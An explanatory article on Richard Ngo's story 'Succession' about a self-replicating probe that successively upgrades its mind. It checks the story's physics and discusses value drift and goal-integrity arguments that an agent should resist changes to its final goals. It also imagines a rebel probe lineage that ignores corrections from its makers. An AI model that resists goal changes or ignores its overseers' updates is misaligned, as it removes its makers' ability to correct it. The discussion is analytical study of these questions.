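# "Succession", Richard Ngo's story of a probe that settles a galaxy

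## What is "Succession", and what happens in it?

"Succession" is a science fiction short story by Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who also writes fiction. Its narrator is a machine of a few hundred kilograms that lands alone in a distant galaxy, turns a solar system into industry, sends copies of itself onwards, meets aliens and makes a treaty with them. A new mind replaces or upgrades its old one four times along the way. Ngo posted the story on 20 December 2023 on his newsletter, Narrative Ark, and on LessWrong, a forum that has long discussed AI risk. It takes about eleven minutes to read. Two years later he included it in *The Gentle Romance*, a book of 22 stories. His *Book Announcement* explained that most of them are revised versions of stories already online.

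Ngo told the physicist Steve Hsu on the podcast Manifold that he had been a research engineer at the AI company DeepMind, spent a year on a philosophy doctorate at Cambridge, and then worked as a futurist at OpenAI. He joined OpenAI in 2021 and published "Succession" while working there as a futurist. Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* reported his resignation in November 2024. He now works independently. MATS's *Richard Ngo*, a short biography from a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists among his interests how large agents change the values of the smaller agents inside them.

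In his introduction to *Stories*, the LessWrong sequence that collects his fiction, Ngo sorts it into traditional short stories, vignettes and fables, and what he calls "AI autofiction". Autofiction usually means a novelist's lightly disguised account of their own life. In Ngo's version, a future AI describes the world from its own perspective. He warns that these pieces tend to assume more technical knowledge than the others, and he recommends starting with "Succession".

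A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from whatever material it finds at its destination. It is often called a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out in the 1940s how a machine could in principle build another machine like itself. The appeal is that only one probe has to land successfully, because it can build the others. Ngo's probe comes from a posthuman civilization, one descended from humanity but so changed that "human" no longer fits. The civilization's territory has a core, the long-settled region from which the probe's makers broadcast new software, and a frontier, the moving outer edge where new probes arrive. Light takes millions of years to travel between them, so nobody at the core can supervise a probe. That raises the worry of value drift, an unintended change in goals over time or over many generations of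 copies. A small error in one copy passes to all of its descendants, and the machines at the frontier may eventually be working towards something their makers never wanted.

The story has five parts, named V1 to V5 after the version of the narrator's mind running in each. The title fits this succession of minds, since neither of the story's two civilizations replaces the other.

### V1: Leaving

"Succession" opens tens of millions of years after the probe set out, as it tries to stop. It has burned almost all its fuel and is still moving at 80% of the speed of light. To slow down further, it dives past the black hole at the centre of the galaxy and fires its engines at full power for a few minutes, a manoeuvre that fails more often than it works. Most probes never get to try it, because space debris destroys them or knocks them off course on the way. This one makes it through, and a century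 later it lands on the outermost rocky planet of a solar system it picked for its mix of rocky planets and gas giants.

The probe follows a plan for industrializing a planet as fast as possible, which its makers found by running trillions upon trillions of simulations. Millions of nearly identical probes elsewhere on the frontier follow the same plan. To keep its mass down, the probe carries no vacuum chambers or lithography machines (the equipment that prints circuits onto chips), so it has to improvise. It takes several years to build its first copy. After half a century there are enough copies for some to specialize, and they build power stations, mines and factories. Their biggest project is a space telescope, which picks up a stream of data that the probe's makers have been broadcasting across millions of light-years. The stream contains all the software that was too large to carry,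 including a new and far more intelligent mind.

### V2: Aggressive

Growth speeds up once the new mind is running, and machinery covers the planet within a few years. The narrator then digs down, lifts the rock into orbit on space elevators, and notices the planet's gravity weakening as it loses mass. A decade later, only a shell remains. The gas giants take several decades because the narrator first has to draw off their atmospheres into orbiting fusion reactors.

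The narrator next takes the star apart for its energy. Human writers have imagined surrounding a star with collectors to catch its light (a Dyson sphere), but the narrator dismisses solar power as too slow, because a star gives off only a tiny fraction of its energy reserves in a year. Instead, it directs energy at one spot on the surface until a huge flare erupts. Artificial black holes in orbit swallow the rising matter and give off radiation. Some of that radiation goes back down to set off more flares, and the narrator stores most of the rest as antimatter, the fuel for new probes.

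After almost a century of putting nearly everything into local growth, the narrator begins launching copies of itself towards other galaxies. Each launch needs so much fuel that gathering it takes several weeks, even with a star to mine, and debris will destroy more than 99% of the probes. The narrator still keeps launching for 100,000 years, aiming millions of probes at hundreds of thousands of galaxies. As the frontier moves away, the chance that a late probe wins an extra galaxy falls to about one in a billion, which the narrator calculates is still worth taking. It plans to stop only when the odds are well below one in a trillion, but before then a signal arrives in an unfamiliar code, from the direction opposite to the core.

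### V3: Rigid

First contact surprises the narrator less than one might expect. Posthumans had spent millions of years estimating where aliens might be, and were about 85% confident that this generation of probes would meet them, so the core had already broadcast two more upgrades for such a meeting. When the narrator installs the first, its motivations rearrange around the single aim of getting the galaxy ready for the aliens.

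The aliens have written their message to be easy to translate. Hundreds of their probes are on the way to the galaxy, which attracted both sides because it lies on the edge of a supercluster, a very large group of galaxies. The first probe should arrive in a few millennia. The narrator spends the wait building computing hardware, because it reasons that negotiations go better the more intelligent both parties are. Its copies around other stars do the same, then send their computers to the meeting place. The nearest copies send moon-sized machines at 1% of the speed of light, and those further away send asteroid-sized ones faster, so that all the machines arrive at about the same time.

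The alien probe will have to run its side's negotiators on computers that its hosts built, so a dishonest host could rig the treaty by rigging the computers. The aliens would discover the fraud once the full records reached their home galaxies, but that takes hundreds of millions of years, and their nearer galaxies must decide before then whether to honour what they receive. So the aliens have sent blueprints for the computers. The narrator presumes they have studied this design so thoroughly that they could detect almost any tampering. It admits that it could find a way round the precautions with more time, but it doesn't have more time, and it builds exactly what the blueprints specify.

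When the first alien probe lands, the narrator lets it use the largest transmitters and telescopes, and the probe downloads a new mind from its home system. Copies of that mind fill half the computers and test them for security. The narrator installs its second upgrade, which creates what it calls a "successor agent" for negotiation. Copies of that agent fill the other half.

### V4: Merging

A final treaty will need confirmation from both home civilizations and a computer made by bringing the galaxy's stars together, so the two sides start on a preliminary treaty to hold until then. First they exchange their evolutionary histories, some sample genomes and connectomes (wiring diagrams of brains), and their early intellectual history. Each side has such detailed models of possible civilizations that it can deduce most of the rest. The aliens evolved to be much more solitary than humans and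 industrialized more slowly, but the two sides now have almost the same technology. Because they colonize space in the same way, they can agree on a clean border.

They first discuss value convergence, a deal in which two civilizations each adjust their values towards the other's. Each plans to fill its territory with beings whose lives are very good by its own standards, so even a slight adjustment by one side may be a large gain for the other. They spend the first few centuries on this, predicting how each change would spread through trillions of minds. For the time being, they rule out the parts of each other's cultures that they find most abhorrent, and they put off deciding whether they could become a single species.

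The two civilizations also trade information. Some of it covers small improvements to probes and computers that one side had overlooked. The more ambitious part concerns other universes. Both civilizations are trying to map every civilization that could arise under any logically possible laws of physics, in the hope of acausal trade. In acausal trade, parties who cannot communicate cooperate by each acting on its model of what the other would do. The posthumans had almost ruled out life in higher dimensions, but the aliens have found a few cases, with seven large dimensions, where minds could plausibly evolve. In return, the posthumans describe some stable forms of civilization that the aliens had not considered.

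### V5: Enduring

The talks never really finish, but turn into joint research that lasts many millions of years while the two sides gather more and more stars to enlarge their computer. Each revision of the treaty is sent home, and the confirmation comes back a billion years later. Billions of colonists, a branch of existing posthuman society, arrive with it. Most newly settled galaxies take in trillions, but this one has the rare equipment for computing on a galactic scale, and it will host a full civilization only after the questions that need such a machine have been worked through.

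By this time, newer agents have taken over the calculations, and the narrator lacks the context to contribute directly. But it is still the symbol of first contact, and others constantly ask for its story, so it upgrades itself one last time, adding skills its original self had no use for, including storytelling and "a proper personality". For a while it is the biggest celebrity in the galaxy. Luxury barely appeals to it, and it spends most of its time in simulations of colonization, designing challenges for others and competing in games the size of galaxies. At the end of the story, it is as restless for growth as ever, but it is also satisfied and has a place in the civilization it had been working for.

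### Times and distances

| Stage | Figure in the story |
|---|---|
| One jump between galaxies | 50 million light-years, mostly at 99.99% of c |
| From the black hole to the chosen solar system | A century |
| First copy of the probe | Several years |
| Enough copies to begin specializing | Half a century |
| Build-up before the first intergalactic launches | Almost a century |
| Period of launching probes | 100,000 years |
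| From the alien signal to the first alien probe | A few millennia |
| Opening work on value convergence | A few centuries |
| Building the galaxy-sized computer | Tens of millions of years |
| Sending the treaty home and getting an answer | A billion years |

A round trip of a billion years puts home about 500 million light-years away, ignoring the expansion of space, or ten jumps of the usual length. The narrator presumably set out from a galaxy that an earlier probe had settled, with several more such galaxies between it and the one where humans evolved. The narration also speeds up. V5 is one of the shortest parts, but it covers at least ten thousand times as many years as V2.

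### Voice, form and epigraph

The narrator uses "I" throughout for the machine that lands, the minds that take over from the original one, and the copies working on other planets, and it never asks whether these are all the same individual. It is bothered by "we", which it catches itself using in V5 for a project it no longer has a part in. The story has no dialogue and no human characters. Humans are mentioned only as distant ancestors, the posthumans stay offstage, and the aliens have no names.

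Most of the prose has the flat tone of an engineer explaining a design, and it discusses failure rates and trade-offs rather than feelings. It is occasionally more casual, as when the narrator says of the aliens that "we kinda knew this was coming". Ngo doesn't make clear which version of the narrator is speaking. The narrator acquires storytelling skills only in V5, when everyone wants to hear about first contact, so the whole text could be the story it tells its admirers. But the early parts are in the present tense, as if V1 were reporting during the flyby.

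The story has almost no conflict. First contact doesn't lead to a battle, the chance to cheat the aliens passes for lack of time, and the narrator describes its own obsolescence in a couple of sentences, without complaint.

Ngo begins the first part with an epigraph, five lines from "Bread dipped in olive oil and salt" by the Irish poet Theo Dorgan, but does not name the poet. *Poetry* (2010), a post on Rose Marie Berger's blog, reproduces the whole poem, which comes from Dorgan's collection *Greek*. Someone sits by the sea at evening eating pistachios and uses half the shell of each nut to prise open the next, "story opening story", on to the end of time. The image suits the plot, since V1 builds the telescope that brings in V2, and each later mind installs its own successor. Years earlier, Ngo had placed the poem last in *25 poems* (2019), an annotated anthology of his favourites, where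 he wrote that he loved "the idea of continuity across time" in it. The epigraph leaves out Dorgan's closing line, in which the stars come out over "the life that I call mine".

In a note after the story, Ngo wrote that he drew part of the idea from his work on models of far-future expansion strategies, and he invited anyone who wanted to collaborate on them to contact him.

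## Could a probe spread between galaxies this way?

Ngo's strategy in "Succession" mostly matches plans that researchers have worked out, but his engine burns far more fuel than they expect an antimatter engine to need. Ngo does not appear to have published the models of far-future expansion that partly inspired the story, so checking his figures means comparing them with other people's and working through the physics. The calculations below are new unless attributed to a named author. They put the story's figures into standard formulas and assume a 300-kilogram probe.

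### From galaxy to galaxy

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) is about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen aliens if intelligent life is likely to arise. If spreading between galaxies takes few resources, their absence is even harder to explain, because aliens from millions of other galaxies have had time to get here.

In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, the part of the probe that lands and copies itself weighs 30 grams. For comparison, a one-gram acorn can build a tree that makes more acorns. Machines take Mercury apart in about 31 years to make a swarm of solar collectors, which powers a fixed launcher. The probe carries only the fuel it needs to stop, as Ngo's does. At 0.99c the probes could reach about four billion galaxies, and the plan sends 40 probes to each. Launching them all would take a little over two hours of the Sun's output with antimatter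 engines, or six hours with slower fusion-powered probes, which gives the paper its title. With a payload of 500 tonnes, their upper limit, the fusion version would take 11,400 years.

| | Armstrong and Sandberg's antimatter probe | Ngo's probe |
|---|---|---|
| Mass that lands | 30 grams | A few hundred kilograms |
| Cruising speed | 0.99c | 0.9999c |
| Fuel factor (kg of fuel per kg of probe, to stop) | About 106 | 500 million |
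| Launches per arrival | Up to 40 | More than 100 |
| Route | Straight to every reachable galaxy | Jumps of 50 million light-years |
| Energy of motion at launch | 3 × 10¹⁸ joules | 9 × 10²⁹ joules |

One launch in the story takes more energy than all 165 billion of Armstrong and Sandberg's antimatter probes put together.

Armstrong and Sandberg see little reason to stop on the way, because a longer trip between galaxies only means a longer wait. Ngo's probes do stop, but this slows the frontier by only about six parts in a million, because the narrator needs perhaps 300 years between reaching a galaxy and launching probes to the next ones, compared with 50 million years in flight. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (2021) relies on the same point, that a civilization's frontier moves at nearly the speed of its spacecraft because flight takes up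 nearly all the time.

The stops don't add much range either. The expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, reports Armstrong's calculation that a probe launched at 0.5c would get 86% further if it stopped every billion years to speed up again, but that the benefit shrinks close to the speed of light. Debris makes the stops necessary in the story. If it destroys 99% of probes over 50 million light-years, only one in 10²⁰ would survive a direct flight of 500 million.

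The number of targets is hard to believe. The narrator aims at hundreds of thousands of galaxies, all tens of millions of light-years away. At the density of bright galaxies that Armstrong and Sandberg use, only about 200 lie within 50 million light-years. To find 200,000, the narrator would have to look out to about 500 million light-years, unless it counts a huge number of dwarf galaxies.

*Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson, 2015) models civilizations that expand until they meet, as the probe and the aliens do in Ngo's story. Each civilization is a sphere that grows at a constant speed, like a bubble in a boiling liquid. Fast expanders end up with most of the universe even if slow ones are more common. Olson assumes that nobody retakes a region that another civilization has filled. One reason, suggested by Sandberg, is that the owners could use up their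 resources before an invader arrived, so the invader would use more resources than it gained. This supports Ngo's peaceful border, at least between civilizations that mainly want resources.

Olson also points out that very fast expansion leaves little time to see it coming. Light crosses 50 million light-years about 5,000 years ahead of a probe at 0.9999c, so a message sent at launch would arrive a few millennia before the probes, as in the story. But light from galaxies the aliens settled ten jumps earlier would have a lead of about 50,000 years. If the aliens take stars apart as the narrator does, posthuman telescopes should have detected the changes well before any message came.

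### The engine

The relativistic rocket equation relates the fuel a rocket needs to its change in speed:

ln(mass ratio) = (change in artanh(v/c)) ÷ (exhaust speed/c)

The mass ratio is the rocket's mass with fuel divided by its mass without fuel, and ln is the natural logarithm. The function artanh keeps growing as the rocket approaches the speed of light. It is 1.10 at 0.8c, 2.65 at 0.99c and 4.95 at 0.9999c, which is why gaining the last fraction of a per cent of light speed takes so much fuel.

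Light is the best possible exhaust, and a perfect "photon rocket" could stop from 0.9999c with a mass ratio of about 141. Ngo's fuel factor is half a billion, which implies an exhaust speed of only 0.25c, or 0.19c if the fuel only slows the probe to 0.8c and the black hole slows it the rest of the way. Armstrong and Sandberg's deliberately cautious 2013 paper assumed about 0.57c for antimatter, as a middle-of-the-road estimate. With that engine, each kilogram of Ngo's probe would need about 6,200 kilograms of fuel. The probe's engines are therefore much worse than the paper's, although the narrator calls them "incredibly efficient".

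Ngo could also have reduced the fuel the probe needs by giving it a magnetic sail, a large magnetic field that slows the probe by pushing against the charged gas in and around the target galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg left such sails out to keep their assumptions conservative. A civilization with millions of years of engineering experience has less reason to do without one.

### Braking at a black hole

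In an earlier version of the story, the probe slowed down with a slingshot around the galaxy's central black hole. A reader on LessWrong objected that this couldn't work. A slingshot changes a spacecraft's direction but not its final speed relative to the body it passes. Spacecraft can gain speed from planets only because planets move around the Sun, and a passing craft takes a little of that motion. The central black hole is roughly at rest in its galaxy, so a slingshot around it would barely slow the probe relative to the galaxy.

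Another reader guessed that Ngo meant the Oberth effect. Ngo agreed and changed the wording to a "powered flyby", though the text of the podcast version keeps the old wording. The effect is that a rocket burn of a given size changes a craft's energy more when the craft is already moving fast. Gravity speeds up a craft as it falls towards a massive body, so the best place to brake is the closest point to that body. In *Oberth Effect Near Sag A*, a physics forum thread, Devin-M quotes an example at Jupiter. A craft passing at 50 kilometres per second, just enough to escape, uses a burn to gain 5 km/s and leaves at 22.9 km/s. In reverse, a braking burn of 5 km/s would cancel an approach speed of 22.9 km/s.

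At 0.8c the gain is smaller but still useful. If the black hole doesn't spin, a probe that sheds nearly all its speed can go no closer than twice the radius of the event horizon and still climb out. A short burn there has to change its speed by about 0.55c, instead of the 0.8c needed in open space. If the story's fuel factor includes this burn, it implies an exhaust speed of about 0.22c, and the probe would reach the black hole with about 15 kilograms of fuel left for each kilogram of its own mass. That fits the narrator's remark that it has already burned almost all its fuel.

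The length of the burn is more of a problem. Losing that much speed in three minutes means a deceleration of about 100,000 times Earth's gravity, which would be hard for a machine full of delicate tools to withstand.

Some readers looked for a way to make the slingshot work. The stars near the black hole do move, so a probe could lose speed by passing close to several of them in turn. But their orbits are too unstable for anyone to plan the route before launch, millions of years ahead, and a telescope pointing forwards at 0.8c might not last long enough for the probe to plan it on arrival.

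### Is the extra speed worth it?

The narrator says that flying 0.0001c slower would halve the energy of a launch but delay its arrival by millennia. The delay is correct, at about 5,000 years over 50 million light-years, but the energy would halve only for a photon rocket. With the story's own fuel factor, the slower probe would need roughly a sixth to a ninth of the energy, because it would carry less fuel for stopping and the launcher would have less mass to push.

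Flying fast still makes sense under Sandberg's rule that a launch is worth delaying to gain speed whenever the faster trip saves more time than the delay adds. The last 0.0001c saves 5,000 years, while the narrator needs about a decade at most to collect the energy for a hundred launches. By that rule it should fly even faster, and the danger from dust is its only reason not to.

Sandberg's work also supports the narrator's decision to spend a century on local growth before its first intergalactic launch. In one of his examples, two groups race to a destination 200 light-years away. The richer group leaves at once at 0.83c and takes 240 years. The other can reach only 0.55c at first, but if it settles nearby systems and uses their resources for a faster launch, it can arrive after 214 years.

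*Relativistic Colonization*, a blog post written in response to Armstrong and Sandberg, describes faster competitors that gather material and copy themselves in flight. A commenter replied that going from 0.99c to 0.999c takes an extraordinary amount of energy for very little gain. Ngo goes further, to 0.9999c, which is 1% faster than 0.99c and gives a civilization about 3% more volume by any given date. With billions of galaxies available, that 3% justifies using a lot of antimatter, especially if aliens will take whatever the probes don't reach first.

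The larger concern in the post is that competition for speed could burn up much of the universe as rocket fuel. The economist Robin Hanson has made a similar argument. The energy figures show that nothing like that happens in "Succession".

### Energy for a launch

A 300-kilogram probe needs 150 million tonnes of fuel to stop. At 0.9999c, an object's kinetic energy is about 70 times its rest energy, so the probe and its fuel have about 9 × 10²⁹ joules of kinetic energy. The Sun gives off that much in about 40 minutes. Making the antimatter adds only a few per cent to the energy needed if the process wastes nothing. Yet the narrator needs several weeks per launch, with equipment it considers far better than solar power.

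Energy losses could explain the gap. The narrator stores radiation as antimatter, converts the stored energy into laser light, and uses that light to push the probe as it moves away. If each step wasted nine-tenths of the energy, 40 minutes would become four weeks. Armstrong and Sandberg were much more optimistic, assuming that a sixth of the Sun's output would end up in their probes. And if mining the star gives a thousand times as much power as its light, the narrator's process must be another thousand times less efficient. Or Ngo may have picked a waiting time that sounded like a lot of energy.

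Even so, the narrator's gambling makes sense. If each launch uses three weeks of a Sun-like star's output, two million launches would use energy equivalent to about a fifth of the Moon's mass, a tiny fraction of the star's mass. A billion would use the equivalent of slightly more than the Earth's mass. If each launch has a one-in-a-billion chance of winning an extra galaxy, that is a very good use of the energy, and it would still be a good one at one in a trillion.

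### Dust

The narrator claims that smaller probes would be more vulnerable to collisions. One reader thought this was backwards, since a smaller target is harder to hit. Ngo replied that the more massive a probe is, the bigger the collision needed to throw it off course should be. Stray atoms and other tiny particles are common, and some might stop a small probe but not a big one. He added that he wasn't very confident about this.

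Sandberg's analysis supports him. It assumes that a probe cannot survive an impact with more energy than it would take to break all the probe's chemical bonds, which is proportional to the probe's mass. By this standard, a grain of about three micrograms could destroy a bare 300-kilogram probe at 0.9999c. But during the journey the probe is attached to 150 million tonnes of fuel. If the whole vehicle were as tough as diamond, destroying it would take a lump of about 1.6 kilograms. The weak point is probably whatever keeps the antimatter away from ordinary matter, because a much smaller impact there could destroy the vehicle.

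Other readers pointed out that almost all the dust hits a fast probe from the front, so it should be long and thin. One proposed a width of 10 centimetres and a length of 1.5 kilometres. Armstrong and Sandberg had the same idea and gave their probe a front of one square centimetre. In their model, a jump of 50 million light-years would destroy only about 1% of such probes. Ngo's narrator loses 99%. Probes of the same toughness travelling at 0.99c would be lost at that rate if their fronts were about 20 centimetres across. Ngo's vehicle is surely wider than that, so his loss rate is plausible, though it depends on how much tougher the vehicle is.

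Heat also limits a probe's speed. Gas hits the front of a fast probe like a particle beam. Sandberg found that in gas as dense as that between the stars, a one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at about 0.997c. A one-metre-long cylinder with a front of one square centimetre could go slightly faster than Ngo's 0.9999c. The gas between galaxies is much thinner, so a wider vehicle could survive most of the trip, but it would need to slow down before entering the target galaxy.

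### Why wait for software?

Another reader asked why the probe has to build a telescope and download its new mind instead of bringing the software along, given that a gram of DNA can store about a billion terabytes. Armstrong and Sandberg likewise expected that all the data their probe needed would weigh no more than a few grams.

Ngo first answered that even one extra gram would require a lot of antimatter. Using a fuel factor of a billion and a hundred launches per arrival, he estimated 100 million kilograms. But that is a tiny fraction of what the rest of the probe needs. Adding a gram to a 300-kilogram probe would lengthen a three-week wait between launches by about six seconds, while the narrator spends decades building the telescope. Ngo suspected that the delay might matter more than the antimatter.

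Ngo's claim that a whole civilization would be too heavy to carry is better supported. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that storing the connections in a human brain would take 100 terabytes. At the density of DNA, a trillion minds of that size would weigh almost 900 kilograms, several times as much as the probe. That is a reason to broadcast the colonists or send them later, but not a reason to broadcast the narrator's next mind. Ngo concluded that this was "probably" a mistake in the story, though he was reluctant to remove the telescope because the plot depends on its detecting the aliens.

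Then a reader suggested that the telescope could receive improvements the makers discovered after launch. Ngo hadn't thought of this, and declared it the official explanation. The timing works, since broadcasts of up to 5,000 years of new research could overtake the probe. Another reader liked the idea because the broadcasts would also stop probes from drifting away from their makers.

The official explanation doesn't fit well with another of Ngo's answers. A reader had noticed that the story contains a huge amount of computation but no experiments. Ngo called this partly deliberate and partly a blind spot. He had assumed that the posthumans had solved almost every problem in physical engineering, and that the remaining questions were mostly about how minds and civilizations develop, which he thought they could study best by simulation. But if engineering is nearly finished, another 5,000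 years of research won't improve a settlement plan much. The updates would have to be mainly about minds, and Ngo had already said that the value of the updates depends on how useful a few thousand more years of research would be. He also conceded that the probes would learn something each time they settled a solar system, and that he should have put this in the story.

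## What happens to the probe's values as its mind changes?

The narrator's mind changes four times in "Succession", but only the second change clearly alters what the narrator wants. The others mostly give it new abilities or hand a job to a better-suited mind.

The probe's makers designed its first two minds, optimizing V1 for the journey, with special circuits for timing the braking manoeuvre, and V2 for settling a galaxy. V1 installs V2 but hardly decides anything, because its plan already includes the telescope that receives the new mind. The aim is still to spread the civilization as fast as possible, and the plan, the machinery and the copies all carry over.

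The makers also wrote the second upgrade, which the narrator runs when the alien signal arrives. The narrator had meant to keep launching probes for hundreds of thousands of years, but now it puts preparing for the aliens first. It keeps its knowledge and industry, and its copies around other stars make the same switch. Ngo calls this version "Rigid".

The third mind, also from the makers, is the "successor agent" that the narrator installs for the negotiations. Ngo leaves it unclear whether this agent replaces the narrator's mind or works beside it, but the narrator still exists in V5, so something of it survives. The narrator's loyalty to the posthumans presumably carries over, since the agent bargains on their behalf. This handoff delegates more than any other because the posthumans' own values are open to negotiation.

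The last upgrade, which adds a personality and social skills, is the only one that is the narrator's own idea. As far as Ngo tells us, the narrator picks the additions itself. Its old tastes and drives don't change.

### Why accept a new goal?

Writers on AI distinguish final goals, which an agent values for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues as a means to something else. An agent should drop an instrumental goal as soon as it finds a better means, but Omohundro (2009) argues in a short conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk*, that it has a strong reason to protect its final goals from change. If an arsonist changed a book-loving agent's goal to burning books, the agent would spend its future working against everything it now cares about. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the same idea, and *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*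 (2020) treats this "goal integrity" as part of a joint Omohundro-Bostrom theory.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when the argument holds. The agent must foresee what a change to itself will lead to, and it must judge that future by the goals it has now. In symbols, it should maximize the first of these sums and not the second:

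Σ u₀(sₜ)  or  Σ uₜ(sₜ)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, u₀ measures how well that state meets the agent's present goals, and uₜ measures how well it meets the goals the agent has at time t. An agent that maximizes the second sum would do best to give itself a goal so easy that it could hardly fail.

By this reasoning, V2 should hesitate before installing V3. If V2 ultimately wanted to win galaxies, installing a mind that stops launching probes would work against that goal. The simplest explanation for why V2 installs V3 is that it wants to serve the civilization that made it. On that reading, launching probes was only a means of doing so, and the arrival of aliens calls for a different means.

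But then the probe hardly needed an upgrade that rearranged its motivations. A mind as intelligent as V2 could presumably work out for itself that meeting aliens matters more than one more galaxy. Perhaps the makers didn't trust it to reach that conclusion, or wanted millions of copies to react alike without consulting each other. Or they may simply have built the probe to install whatever they send. In that case it accepts new goals out of obedience, and its makers have deliberately switched off the tendency that Omohundro describes.

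Some philosophers doubt that a rational agent needs to protect its goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Rhyss summarizes a paper, written with Helena Ward and Jen Semler, which argues that an agent can abandon a goal without ever failing to pursue a goal it has. The agent pursues the old goal until the change, and afterwards it no longer has that goal. If so, it would be rational for V2 to install V3, whatever V2 wanted before.

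One critic of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* simplified an example from the paper, in which Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose interest and never finish. The critic argues that Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and is choosing something that will prevent it. I see no good way around this argument for V2, which plans hundreds of thousands of years ahead and can hardly ignore what an upgrade will make it do next.

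### Checking a mind from home

Ngo explains in detail how the aliens guard against a dishonest host, but the narrator just installs the mind it receives from home.

The narrator recognizes the alien signal by its direction and its code, but an impostor who knew the makers' code and transmitted from somewhere between the probe and the core could fake both. A digital signature, which Ngo doesn't mention, would partly solve this problem. The makers would sign each broadcast with a secret key, and the probe would carry a matching public key to confirm that the message was genuine.

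Even a valid signature would only show who sent the mind. The narrator would still have to judge what the mind wanted, which is difficult when it is far more intelligent than the narrator. The alien probe is in a more awkward position, since it downloads its new mind through its hosts' telescopes.

### Fixed values or corrections?

The makers could have avoided this risk by sending no new minds and permanently fixing the probe's values. Advanced AI might make such "lock-in" possible for millions or even trillions of years. A civilization could store whole minds, which can judge cases that written rules don't cover, and protect the files with error correction. At the error rate of ordinary computer memory, storing every bit five times and keeping five backups of the whole would give a petabyte about a 99.9% chance of surviving intact for a billion years, as long as someone keeps replacing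 the hardware.

A perfectly preserved goal can still be misapplied. Imagine a civilization that locks in the aim of creating as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs finds an argument that a new design would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument exploits a flaw in the way all the civilization's AIs reason, and the design produces something else, even though the stored goal hasn't changed. The civilization could ban philosophical arguments to be safe, but then it would have no way to discover that it had locked in a mistake.

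Updates let the makers correct a probe after launch, although the corrections may arrive very late. A broadcast travels at the speed of light, so it eventually overtakes any probe, and it takes fewer resources than sending a second, faster one. Another proposal is to launch probes slowly enough that faster ones could overtake them if the makers changed their minds. But reaching a galaxy early is so valuable that anyone who can build the faster probe should send it from the start.

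If the makers discovered a moral mistake 100,000 years after a launch, their correction would need about 19 jumps of 50 million light-years each, or nearly a billion light-years, to catch up with the frontier. It would gain about 5,300 years per jump, because the probes travel slightly slower than the correction and stop for 300 years. Later minds in the galaxies along the way could still adopt the correction, but they couldn't restore the stars they had taken apart or any young life they had destroyed.

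### Would the fastest lineage take over?

Updates also work only on probes that listen. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, argues that in a long enough race through space, the colonists at the front will be the ones whose values make them fastest, whatever the first colonists wanted. In the model, "seeds" fly to "oases" such as stars, grow colonies there and launch more seeds. The average number of successful descendants per colony is:

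G = R(s) ÷ (C × A)

R(s) is the resources a colony has after growing for a time s, C is the resources needed to launch one seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip. If G were above 1 at the front, some colony could launch its seeds a little earlier, still replace itself and pull ahead. The race therefore pushes G down to 1, and the leaders travel at the highest average speed that still lets them replace themselves.

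In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson describes colonists who come to spend almost nothing on luxuries, use up their surroundings and move on. A strong central government could prevent this if colonists policed each other for long enough. The centre can overrun anyone who breaks away while it is still getting richer and more advanced, but it can't catch them once its growth and innovation slow down. Ngo assumes that the posthumans have already solved almost every engineering problem, which is the condition under which Hanson expects central control to fail.

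Ngo's probes have some protection from selection because they are nearly identical and go through few generations. Hanson assumes that no seed can reliably and quickly cross a million light-years in one trip, but Ngo's probes cross 50 million. At ten light-years a hop, colonists would need 10,000 generations to cross a galaxy the size of the Milky Way, while the posthuman frontier meets the aliens after about ten intergalactic jumps. Much copying also happens within each solar system, but good error correction could keep those copies alike.

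The third protection, the stream of updates from the core, is the weakest because a probe that ignored it could spread faster. A rebel could carry V2's software on board, adding perhaps a few grams, and skip the decades spent building a telescope. If that saved 30 years at each stop, its descendants would be 300 years ahead after ten jumps. Flying only 0.00001c faster would gain another 500 years per jump. The narrator says its own speed is the best compromise, so the faster rebels would lose more probes on the way, but the survivors would arrive first. Hanson also thinks even a moderately developed colony could defend itself against later arrivals.

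The story's safeguards make a breakaway lineage unlikely, but they offer no way to bring one back. Selection may have less to change than Hanson's argument suggests, because the makers already designed the probe to live like one of his colonists. A rebel lineage would differ mainly in what it did once it no longer had to race. Hanson claims only that there is at least a 5% chance that his forecast's assumptions fit at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now.

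### The treaty

A lineage that stopped listening to the core would have no reason to respect a treaty either, so V4's bargain depends on probes across the frontier staying loyal while the two sides negotiate and wait for an answer from home.

Each side deduces the other's values mainly from its origins, which is plausible up to a point. It makes sense that the aliens' solitary ancestors influenced their culture. But history also depends on chance. Something as chaotic as the weather can affect which individuals are born, so even an observer who had watched thousands of civilizations develop could predict the next one only to a limited extent. Each side also supplies the evidence about itself, so it could exaggerate how much it hated some custom and demand more in return for tolerating it. Ngo worries about rigged computers but doesn't discuss this kind of cheating.

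Banning the practices each side most abhors is a good start for the preliminary treaty, since a practice that horrifies one side may matter little to the other.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each civilization can make one change to its values by which it loses 1, by its present standards, and the other gains 5. If both make their changes, each gains 4 overall.

| | Aliens change | Aliens don't change |
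|---|---|---|
| **Posthumans change** | Both gain 4 | Posthumans lose 1, aliens gain 5 |
| **Posthumans don't change** | Posthumans gain 5, aliens lose 1 | Neither gains |

Each side would do best to keep its own values while the other changed, so a promise alone is a weak basis for a deal that has to last billions of years. A real change of values is more stable, because a civilization that has come to dislike a practice won't be tempted to bring it back. But it is hard to prove to the other side that the change is real.

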